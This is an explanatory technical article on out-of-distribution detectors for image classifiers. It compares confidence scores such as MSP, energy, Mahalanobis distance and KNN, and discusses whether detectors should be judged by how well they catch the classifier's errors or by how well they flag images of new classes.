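# Failure detection and new-class detection as goals for out-of-distribution detectors in image classifiers

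## What is a detector asked to flag?

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to give every image one label from a fixed list, even when none of the labels fits. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a fox "cat" or "dog", and it will also label some photographs of cats "dog". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are a safeguard against such errors. A detector scores each image and flags those that score below a threshold, so that a person or a fallback procedure can step in before anyone relies on the classifier's label.

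"Out-of-distribution" loosely means unlike the classifier's training data. Researchers have never agreed on which images a detector should flag under that definition, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) call out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined" in *ImageNet-OOD*.

### From an image to a confidence score

Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, which work in stages. Nearly all of the network goes into turning pixels into features, a long list of numbers that summarises the image. A final layer combines the features into one number per class, the logit. A larger logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

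$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 95% and 5%, and the classifier outputs "cat".

A confidence score is any number meant to be high when the classifier's answer deserves trust. The simplest is the largest softmax probability, which is 0.95 in this case. Researchers call it the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or the softmax baseline. It requires no retraining and almost no extra computation. With two classes, it cannot fall below 0.5. Other detectors compute their scores directly from the logits or the features.

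To turn a score $s(x)$ into a decision, the developer picks a threshold $\tau$. The detector keeps the image $x$ if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it otherwise. At a threshold of 0.8, it keeps the cat above but flags an image with logits of 2 and 1, whose largest probability is 73%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) points out that a higher threshold rejects more images, and the developer has to balance that loss against the error rate on the images the detector keeps.

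MSP is an unreliable estimate of how often a classifier is right, so an MSP of 0.95 may not mean 95 correct predictions out of 100. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attribute such values to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. A detector can still use these scores because it needs only their order. Images to keep should tend to score higher than images to flag.

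### Two ways for images to change

In-distribution (ID) data are images from the same source and the same classes as the training data. In practice, the ID data are the standard test set, which the makers of a dataset collect along with the training images and set aside. Images that arrive after deployment can differ from ID data in their source or their class.

Covariate shift changes how images look but not which classes they belong to. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes while $P(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. A dog of a breed missing from the training data is also a case of covariate shift, since "dog" is still the correct label.

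Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, such as the fox. Formally, the new data and the training data have no labels in common, so every label the classifier can choose is wrong. Researchers often grade these images by how closely they resemble the training images. For a cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is "near OOD" and a photograph of a house number is "far OOD".

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, so an image can move along both at once. The house number does, because it belongs to a new class and looks nothing like a pet photograph. The two axes are less distinct than they are in the formulas. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. In that case, a cat is arguably just an unfamiliar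 kind of animal, although "cat" is strictly a new class.

### Six images and two goals

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an imaginary classifier that separates apes from bears. The table gives a similar example for the cat-and-dog classifier, using six images and invented MSP values.

| Image | Classifier's answer | Group | MSP | New-class detection | Failure detection | Do the goals agree? |
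|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | cat | correct | 0.99 | keep | keep | yes |
| Misread cat | dog | wrong | 0.75 | keep | flag | **no** |
| Blurred dog, read correctly | dog | correct | 0.85 | keep | keep | yes |
| Blurred dog, misread | cat | wrong | 0.60 | keep | flag | **no** |
| Fox | dog | new | 0.90 | flag | flag | yes |
| House number | cat | new | 0.55 | flag | flag | yes |

The goal of new-class detection is to flag images whose true class is not among the training classes. The goal of failure detection is to flag every image that the classifier gets wrong, including all new-class images, which count as wrong by definition. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) named failure detection "out-of-model-scope detection" in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with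 camera-guided aircraft landing, still uses that term.

Both goals require a detector to flag new-class images and accept known-class images that the classifier labels correctly. They differ on known-class images that the classifier mislabels, which should be flagged only if the goal is failure detection. This difference matters more when the classifier makes more mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier mislabelled 1.7% of its test images, so a detector should flag nearly the same images in that test set under either goal. Their classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, mislabelled 20.7%, so the goals conflict on about a fifth of those test images.

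Under both goals in the table, a detector should accept the blurred dog that the classifier labels correctly, because blur alone does not determine whether an image is flagged. If "out-of-distribution" is read literally, the detector should flag the dog, since a blurred image is unusual for a classifier trained on sharp photographs. Some researchers have used the term this way. According to Yang and colleagues, the evaluation of Generalized ODIN, a 2020 detector, counted every covariate-shifted image as out-of-distribution, whereas later benchmarks counted them all as in-distribution on the grounds that a good classifier should handle such images.

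For new-class detection, the makers of a dataset can label each image as known or new once, and the labels hold for every classifier trained on the same classes. For failure detection, the labels depend on the classifier and can change when it is retrained, since retraining may correct the error on the misread cat but introduce one on another cat. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) observes that classifiers are rarely perfect on the images they learned from, so data that everybody calls in-distribution often include failures.

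### AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR

Accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector. If a classifier is right on 98 images out of 100, a useless detector that never flags anything still makes the right decision 98 times. Most work on OOD detection therefore reports the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of images that should be kept and pass the detector against the share that should be flagged but also pass, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen image that should be kept scores higher than a randomly chosen image that should be flagged. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 100%.

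Under new-class detection, four of the six images should be kept (0.99, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60) and two should be flagged (0.90 and 0.55), which makes eight pairs. The clear cat scores higher than both images to flag. The other three images to keep score higher than the house number but lower than the fox. Five of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 62.5%. Under failure detection, two images should be kept (0.99 and 0.85) and four should be flagged (0.75, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.55), which again makes eight pairs. The clear cat scores higher than all four images to flag, and the correctly labelled blurred dog scores higher than all of them except the fox. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 87.5%. The scores are the same in both calculations, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which images the researchers counted as images to keep.

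The other common figure is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. "Positive" here means an image that should pass. The researcher sets the threshold so that 95% of the positives pass, then measures what percentage of the images that should be flagged also pass. Suppose the goal is new-class detection and the test images are 20 photographs of cats and dogs and 10 of foxes. The researcher sets the threshold so that 19 of the 20 pets pass. If three foxes also score above it, the FPR95 is 30%. A lower rate is better, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, reported reducing it from 34.7% to 4.3%.

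FPR95 is measured at one threshold and AUROC averages over all thresholds, so two detectors can rank differently on the two measures. Neither measure includes the classifier's accuracy, and researchers who study failure detection often prefer measures that do.

### One score, two tests, separate literatures

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, date the study of classifiers that can decline to answer back to 1970, and distinguish two reasons for declining. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs in regions where the classes overlap, while novelty rejection is for inputs with little or nothing similar in the training data. The first is aimed mainly at images like the misread cat and the second at images like the fox. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces OOD detection to work on novelty detection from 2003 and on open-set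 recognition from 2013.

In a 2017 conference paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the same score, MSP, on both problems for neural networks. They first tested whether MSP separates a classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC was 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 87% for CIFAR-100. They then tested whether MSP separates test images from foreign inputs. Against photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, the AUROC was 95% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for the CIFAR-100 classifier. The digit classifier reached 85% against letters in printed typefaces. They offered these results as a baseline that they hoped others would beat.

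Two details of the second test matter for the later dispute. First, its out-of-distribution inputs included images of new classes, random noise and, in a speech experiment, recordings to which the researchers added street and airport sounds without changing the words, which is covariate shift. Second, the paper describes the in-distribution inputs in two ways. Its general account includes only correctly classified test images, while its section on vision includes all test images. The proportions reported with the results fit the general account. In the tests against random noise, in-distribution images make up 50% of the total for digits, 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, a share that shrinks as the classifiers' error rates grow. If the second test did leave out misclassified images, nobody had to decide whether a detector should keep them.

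Later researchers did have to decide, mostly within separate fields. In misclassification detection, they compare correct with wrong answers on the ordinary test set, which contains no new classes. In selective classification, a classifier can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Researchers usually test it on the same kind of test set and measure the error rate among the answers it gives. In open-set recognition, they train a classifier on some of the classes in a dataset and test it on all of them, so it must label the familiar classes and detect the rest. OOD detection has much the same aim, but researchers typically take the unfamiliar images from a different dataset.

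The separation led researchers to duplicate ideas and leave similar methods uncompared. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found that the same idea, training with outlier images from other datasets, had been presented as new under the names "outlier exposure" and "background modeling". Jaeger and colleagues identified three technically similar methods, one each from misclassification detection, selective classification and OOD detection, that no one had compared before their study. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, still describe most work as treating OOD detection and the prediction of errors on known classes as independent problems.

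In new-class detection, a detector should keep every image of a known class, including the cat that the classifier labels "dog", and flag only images of new classes, such as the fox and the house number. In failure detection, it should keep only the images that the classifier labels correctly, so it should also flag the mislabeled cat.

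## How do the main detection scores work?

MSP is a post-hoc score, meaning that it requires no retraining. Researchers have since proposed many others, mostly to find new classes more reliably. Yang and colleagues tested MSP against eight of them: max-logit, energy, max-cosine, Mahalanobis distance, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), ViM, ReAct and ASH. All eight use information that the softmax function removes or never receives.

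The scores differ mainly in the stage of the network they draw on. The final layer computes the logit of class $k$ from the features $h$:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Each class $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, called the bias, and both stay fixed after training. Some scores use only the logits $z_k$, some only the features $h$, and some both. In every formula below, a higher score is a stronger reason for the detector to keep the image.

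### Max-logit and energy

The simplest change to MSP is to skip the softmax and take the largest logit:

$$s_{\text{max-logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed this score for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes. Their main example is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many of which look alike. When a photograph contains strong evidence for three similar breeds of dog, the classifier has to divide the softmax probability among them. The photograph then gets a low MSP because its exact class is hard to determine, even though everything in it is familiar. Logits have no fixed total, so strong evidence for one breed does not reduce the logit of another.

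The energy score combines all the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The largest logit dominates this sum, so the energy score is close to max-logit but slightly higher. The name comes from physics, where likely states have low energy. Strictly, the energy is the negative of this score, and detectors reverse the sign so that familiar images score high.

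Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, expected the score to expose new classes because of the way classifiers learn. For a training image of class $y$, the usual loss is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Training reduces this loss by raising the logit of the true class and lowering the others. Since the largest logit dominates the energy score, this raises the score of training images. Images of new classes are not used in training, so they should score lower. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because nothing in the loss prevents an image of a new class, such as a fox, from getting a large "dog" logit.

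Liu and colleagues also derived the exact relation between the two scores and MSP:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The logarithm of MSP is therefore max-logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for known classes, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between known and new images. In an example from the paper, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gives one of its own test images an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number an MSP of 0.99, but their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

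### Two images on which MSP and energy disagree

Suppose a classifier has three classes, husky, malamute and teapot, and gives one photograph the logits (10, 9.5, 0). Their exponentials are about 22,026, 13,360 and 1, which add up to 35,387. The MSP is 22,026 divided by 35,387, or 0.62, and the energy score is the natural logarithm of 35,387, or 10.47.

A second photograph has the logits (5, 0, 0). The exponentials are about 148.4, 1 and 1, which add up to 150.4, so the MSP is 0.99 and the energy score is 5.01. This photograph has a higher MSP than the first but a lower energy score, so a detector that had to flag one of the two would flag the first using MSP and the second using energy.

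The table adds two further sets of logits to show where the disagreement comes from.

| Logits (husky, malamute, teapot) | MSP | Max-logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9.5, 0) | 0.62 | 10 | 10.47 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |
| (5, 4.5, −5) | 0.62 | 5 | 5.47 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 10 | 10.00 |

Subtracting 5 from every logit turns (10, 9.5, 0) into (5, 4.5, −5). The MSP stays at 0.62 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. Max-logit and the energy score both fall by 5.

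Max-logit and energy have the opposite weakness. The logits (10, 9.5, 0) are a near tie and (10, 0, 0) a clear decision, yet max-logit is 10 for both, and energy gives the near tie the higher score. By the relation above, the energy score equals max-logit plus $\log(1/\text{MSP})$, so for a given top logit it rises as the classifier becomes less certain which class is correct. The added term cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

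The first photograph's high logits are useful for new-class detection because they are evidence that it shows a known breed. The near tie matters more for failure detection, because "husky" may be the wrong label. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) gives a general reason to expect this. Training fits the softmax output to the probability of each label given the image, so scores based on that output should best reflect whether a label is correct. Scores that bypass the softmax lose some of that information, which Xia and Bouganis try to retain in a combined score called SIRC.

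### Max-cosine

A logit can be large because the features point in the same direction as the weights of a class, or simply because the features are large numbers. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separated the two. Leaving out the bias, the logit is a product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the features and the weights:

$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \, \cos(h, w_k)$$

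The weight vectors of different classes have nearly the same length after training, so max-logit is roughly the length of the features multiplied by the largest cosine. Max-cosine keeps only the second factor:

$$s_{\text{max-cosine}}(x) = \max_k \cos(h, w_k)$$

Doubling all the features of an image shows how the scores differ. Without biases, the logits (10, 9.5, 0) become (20, 19, 0). Max-logit doubles, and MSP rises from 0.62 to 0.73 because the gap between the top two logits has widened. Max-cosine stays the same because scaling the features doesn't change their direction. Adding a constant to every logit, by contrast, would leave MSP unchanged.

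*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) gives two reasons for ignoring length. The features of new-class images can be long, which raises their logits, and a class with longer weights or a larger bias can produce a high logit for a new image assigned to that class. The paper also replaces each class's weights with the average features of its training images, so that the score measures how closely an image resembles a typical member of the class. Zhang and Xiang instead proposed a weighted sum of max-cosine and feature length, arguing that the two complement each other.

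### Distance from the training images

Another approach is to ignore the logits and ask how far the features of an image lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, dense at the centre and thinner further out. They average the features of the training images in class $c$ to get its centre $\mu_c$. They then measure how features vary around their centres, which gives a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is

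$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre. Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of its usual spread. For example, if a class is centred at (0, 0) and its two features vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 9, because a value of 3 is more unusual for the second feature than for the first.

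The Gaussian assumption comes from a link with softmax. If the features form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. The logarithm of each cloud's density contains the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, but Mahalanobis distance includes it. An image that is far from every cloud but much closer to one than to the others can therefore have a softmax probability near 1 and still get a very low Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues call the softmax output "label-overfitted" for this reason.

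Although Gaussian clouds imply softmax probabilities, a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they "might" be. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the assumption that they were Gaussian.

Their alternative, KNN, requires no assumption about shape. It first rescales the features of every training image to length 1 and stores them. It then rescales the features of a new image in the same way and measures the distance $r_k$ to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

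$$s_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -r_k(x)$$

Here $k$ is the number of neighbours, not classes. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. With values this large, one odd training image close to the new image has little effect on the score. KNN also avoids inverting $\Sigma$, which can be numerically unstable, but it has to store the features of the training images and search them for each new image.

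The rescaling makes KNN similar to max-cosine. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is two minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so both scores depend only on direction. However, max-cosine compares an image with one weight vector per class, while KNN compares it with individual training images, regardless of class. An image close to equal numbers of huskies and malamutes can therefore get a high KNN score, even though its neighbours don't make its label clear.

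Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to both families of scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that feature scores measure whether an image's features are far from those seen in training, that logit scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to choose, and that neither measures whether the image comes from a new class. Their description of logit scores fits MSP better than max-logit or energy, since the near tie between husky and malamute gets a high energy score. Their objection to feature scores is harder to answer, because a classifier trained to separate cars from trucks need not learn features that distinguish trucks from dogs. If an image of a dog produces the features of a truck, it will get a truck's score from any method that uses those features or the logits.

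### ViM

ViM, a score from 2022, combines features and logits. The features of training images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variation, which form the main subspace. The part of an image's features outside that subspace is the residual, $h^\perp$. It should be small for images that resemble the training data, so a large residual suggests a new class.

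As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) describe it in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ViM appends the length of the residual to the logits as a "virtual logit". The virtual logit works like the logit of an additional class for images that fit none of the others. The softmax probability of this class rises with the residual and falls as the real logits grow. Ranking images by that probability, from lowest to highest, is equivalent to ranking them from highest to lowest by

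$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha \lVert h^\perp \rVert$$

The first term is the energy score, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the residual to be comparable to the logits. Suppose an image has three features, (4, 3, 2), and the training images vary only in the first two, so the residual has length 2. If the energy score is 9 and $\alpha = 1$, the ViM score is 9 − 2 = 7. An image with the same logits and no residual would score 9.

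ViM can flag an image that has high logits but an unusual combination of features. Xia and Bouganis do not expect ViM's residual to identify errors on known classes, because it is calculated separately from the final layer that chooses the label.

### ReAct and ASH

ReAct and ASH edit the features before the final layer computes the logits. The individual numbers in $h$ are also called activations. ReAct clips every activation at a fixed ceiling $c$:

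$$h_i' = \min(h_i, c)$$

The idea is that images of new classes sometimes produce a few extremely large activations, which inflate the logits. If the developer sets the clipping threshold $c$ above most activations on training images, clipping should remove more from images of new classes than from images of known ones. The final layer then computes logits from the clipped activations, and the detector usually uses their energy score as its detection score.

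ASH instead sets all but the largest activations to zero, on the assumption that a trained network produces more detail than classification needs. It may then rescale the remaining activations. Yang and colleagues used a variant called ASH-B, which gives every remaining activation the same value while preserving the original total.

For the activations (1, 2, 9, 4), ReAct with a ceiling of 5 lowers the one extreme value and gives (1, 2, 5, 4). ASH-B, if it keeps the top half, gives (0, 0, 8, 8) because it divides the original total of 16 equally between the two activations it keeps. ReAct leaves most of the pattern intact, while ASH-B preserves only the total and which activations were largest. Both methods apply the same rule to every image, regardless of the predicted class.

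### Newer scores

No score from 2025 or 2026 has clearly replaced this set. *CADRef* (2025) introduces a new post-hoc score and still compares it with MSP, max-logit, energy, ReAct and ViM, among others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier test a wider range, including several newer variations on the same ideas. NeCo divides an image's features as ViM does and measures the length of the part inside the main subspace relative to their full length. NCI combines the length of the features with their alignment to the class weights, the two quantities that Zhang and Xiang separated. Maha++ rescales the features to length 1, as KNN does, and then applies the Mahalanobis formula.

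### Methods that change the training

All the scores above leave the classifier unchanged. Other methods change its training, which takes more computation but can teach the network things that a post-hoc score cannot recover. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), for example, replaces the final layer with one that computes cosines, so the network learns from the start to classify by direction. Max-cosine applies a similar idea after ordinary training.

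Outlier exposure trains the classifier on its normal task with the known images and, as Salehi and colleagues explain, also trains it to give every class the same softmax probability on the outliers. If this behavior generalizes to new classes that were not among the outliers, MSP detects those classes better.

Liu and colleagues use outliers to train the energy score instead. They add a penalty when the energy score of a known image falls below one limit, and another when the score of an outlier rises above a second, lower limit. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to this training problem gives the same class probabilities as an ordinary classifier, while its energy score separates known images from outliers as well as a classifier trained only for that purpose. One network can do both because adding the same constant to every logit changes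 the energy score but not the softmax. The result also means that training fits the score to the outliers the developer supplied, so new classes that do not resemble them may still go undetected.

ConfidNet is designed to detect errors on known classes. It adds a confidence head to the classifier and trains it to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. This probability equals the MSP when the classifier is right and is lower when the classifier is wrong, because the MSP then belongs to the wrong class. The misread cat in the earlier six-image table had an MSP of 0.75 for "dog", which leaves 0.25 for "cat", so the head would learn to output 0.25 for that image. After training, the head estimates this probability from the features, without the true label.

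## Should a detector be judged by the classifier's errors or by new classes?

Most of the scores above come from research on new classes, while ConfidNet targets the classifier's own errors. Guérin and colleagues favor judging a detector by those errors. They write about classifiers inside safety-critical machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. They call the detector a runtime monitor because it rejects unsafe predictions before the rest of the machine acts on them. For that purpose, they argue, a prediction is unsafe if it is wrong, whatever the image looks like.

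### Model scope and its proxy

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of images it labels correctly:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the true label of image $x$. Failure detection therefore means flagging every image outside the scope.

In research on OOD detection, the detector's goal is instead to tell whether an image comes from the same distribution as the training data. Guérin and colleagues call this a proxy for finding the classifier's errors. It rests on the belief that a network does well on images like its training data and badly on others. A proxy makes sense when the real target is hard to measure, but anyone with labelled test images can run the classifier and see which ones it gets wrong.

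Whether an image is out-of-distribution is an unreliable proxy for whether the classifier will get it wrong, partly because a classifier can be right about images unlike its training data. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps and tested a ResNet-34 network on them. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If the mildest step counts as out-of-distribution, a detector that flags all of those images discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. If it counts as in-distribution, someone has to choose the later step at which images become out-of-distribution, and there is no natural cutoff.

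Second, a classifier can be wrong about images that closely resemble its training data, like the misclassified cat in the six-image table. A detector that accepts every familiar image lets those errors through, which makes the system less safe. The first problem, rejecting images the classifier gets right, makes the system less available. Testing on new classes avoids that problem, because a cat-and-dog classifier is never right about a fox, but it doesn't show whether the detector catches errors on familiar images.

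### What a perfect detector misses

To find out how much this matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues assumed a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three in-distribution datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images altered slightly to make the network fail. They ran the 27 pairings on two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, making 54 tests.

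A perfect detector, simulated in each test by copying the dataset labels, flagged every image from the out-of-distribution set and accepted every image from the ordinary test set. Its recall was the share of the classifier's errors that it flagged. The median recall over the 18 tests with new classes was below 0.93, so the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those tests. Everything it flagged in them was a real failure. On shifted and attacked images, its recall was lower, and it also flagged many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

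A recall near 0.93 may sound tolerable, but it depends heavily on how many new-class images the researchers put into the test. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all images comes from new classes and the classifier mislabels a share $e$ of the others. A perfect new-class detector then catches this share of the failures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

Benchmarks can contain as many images from new classes as from known ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standardised benchmark for OOD detectors, uses 45,000 ordinary ImageNet images for testing, and one of its new-class sets has 49,000. A deployed classifier may receive a much smaller share of new-class images. If 100 of 10,000 images are from new classes and the classifier misclassifies 5% of the other 9,900, there are 495 misclassified known-class images and 595 failures in all. A perfect new-class detector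 would catch 100 of these failures, or 17%. Of the answers it let through, 5% would still be wrong, compared with 5.95% without a detector.

The table applies the formula to other cases. Each cell gives the share of failures that a perfect new-class detector catches.

| Images from new classes | 1% of known images misread | 5% misread | 20% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
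| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

The calculation treats all failures as equally harmful. If a missed fox did ten times as much damage as a misread cat, the 100 new images in the example would account for 67% of the damage, and a new-class detector would be much more useful. The calculation also doesn't measure how well a real failure detector would do. A perfect one is hard to imagine. For a two-class classifier that never meets a new class, it would amount to a perfect classifier, because every flagged "dog" would have to be a cat. The example does show that where new classes are rare and ordinary mistakes are common, no improvement in new-class detection can remove most of the errors.

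### Six monitors under two goals

The goal also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six: MSP, energy, ReAct combined with each of these two, Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which flags any image whose features fall outside the smallest box containing the features of the training images. They compared each pair of detectors with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one beats the other consistently enough across the 54 tests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

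Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious monitor, with the highest recall, when monitors were judged by the classifier's errors, but not when they were judged by the out-of-distribution (OOD) labels. The benefit of adding ReAct to MSP or energy was also clearer when errors were the standard. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD experiments are an unreliable way to choose a monitor for catching errors.

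That conclusion is sound for OOD detection in the broad sense, but it is less informative about new classes. The comparison pools all 54 tests, and 36 of them contain shifted or attacked images, some of which the classifier gets right. Those images alone could change a ranking. The five monitors that need a threshold also used the one with the best F1 value, a combined measure of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labels that a deployed system lacks.

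The same paper shows that the goal can change how developers build a monitor. The paper's ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all the training images treats those 127 as examples of what to accept. Leaving misclassified training images out raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but statistically clear gain, while its average precision stayed at 0.68. For new-class detection, there would be no reason to leave these images out, because they still belong to known classes.

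### Stated purpose and actual test

Jaeger and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing the stated aims of OOD detection papers with their experiments. These papers commonly begin with the danger that a classifier will fail silently when its inputs differ from the training data, but their experiments measure how well a detector separates one dataset from another. Jaeger and colleagues' examples include the papers that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. Such experiments reward a detector for accepting an in-distribution image even when the classifier mislabels it, although the detector was meant to catch silent mistakes of that kind.

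They also object that these tests cover too narrow a range of failures. Photographs from a new hospital scanner, unfamiliar breeds of a known animal and satellite images from another season fall between ordinary test images and new classes. Researchers who study classifier robustness had already built many such datasets, but hardly anyone had used them to test confidence scores.

Researchers can fix a mismatch between a detector's purpose and its test by changing either one. Jaeger and colleagues want them to change the test wherever there is a classifier whose mistakes matter. They accept testing against outlier labels in anomaly detection, where there may be no classification task or class labels. Their argument is therefore strong against a paper that promises safety and reports only new-class AUROC, but it doesn't apply to a paper whose purpose is to find new classes.

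### Why find new classes?

Open-set recognition gives a reason to judge a detector by new classes. Zhang and colleagues regard naming known classes correctly as the task of any classifier, and count only spotting new ones as OOD detection. This division is practical because a better classifier will mislabel fewer cats but still has no label for a fox if foxes weren't among its training classes.

They also state the goal as a quantity to minimise, the open space risk, which they adapt from earlier work on open-set recognition. If $A_{\text{new}}$ is the share of new-class images that the detector accepts and $A_{\text{known}}$ the share of known-class images that it accepts, the risk is

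$$R = \frac{A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{new}} + A_{\text{known}}}$$

A detector that accepts 30% of new images and 95% of known ones has a risk of 0.30 / 1.25, or 24%. A misclassified cat image raises $A_{\text{known}}$ as much as a correctly classified one, so accepting either one lowers the risk. The risk also doesn't depend on how common new classes are. In the earlier batch of 10,000 images, this detector would accept 30 new images and 9,405 known ones, so only 0.3% of the accepted images would be new. The risk measures how well a detector separates new images from known ones, and a team that wants to know how often its system will be wrong needs another measure.

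Separating the groups is useful in itself when someone is looking for new classes. Yang and colleagues say new-class detection still matters for data collection and continual learning. In continual learning, a system keeps learning after its first training, for instance by adding classes, and its developers have to find images of those classes. Suppose they want the 100 new images from the batch of 10,000. A perfect new-class detector returns only those 100. A perfect failure detector returns 595 images to sort through, and 83% of them show cats and dogs. Failure detection is therefore a poor search tool, because of the same 17% overlap that made new-class detection a poor safeguard.

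Species discovery is an even clearer case for judging a detector by new classes. Suppose ecologists run a classifier over a million photographs from automatic cameras in a forest, hoping to find an animal that is not on the classifier's list of species. If the classifier mistakes a deer for an elk, they can correct the error later or ignore it. But they want to see any unlisted animal, whatever label the classifier gives it. A detector chosen for catching errors could fill their review queue with misclassified deer.

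What to do with a flagged image depends on why the classifier misread it, which a failure flag alone does not show. A person can quickly relabel the misread cat because the right answer is on the list. The fox belongs to none of the listed classes, so that image has to go to someone who can identify it, and if foxes keep arriving, the developers need to add a class and retrain. If most of the misread images are blurred, the remedy may be more blurred training photographs or a cleaner lens.

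This last argument for new-class detection is weaker than the others. A team benefits from knowing why an image is a problem, but that doesn't mean a detector should accept misread images. A machine should not act on the classifier's answer in any of the three cases, and the differences between them matter only afterwards. The uses in discovery and data collection don't have this weakness, but they require a detector that can find new classes reliably, and Li, Lu and colleagues doubt that current methods can.

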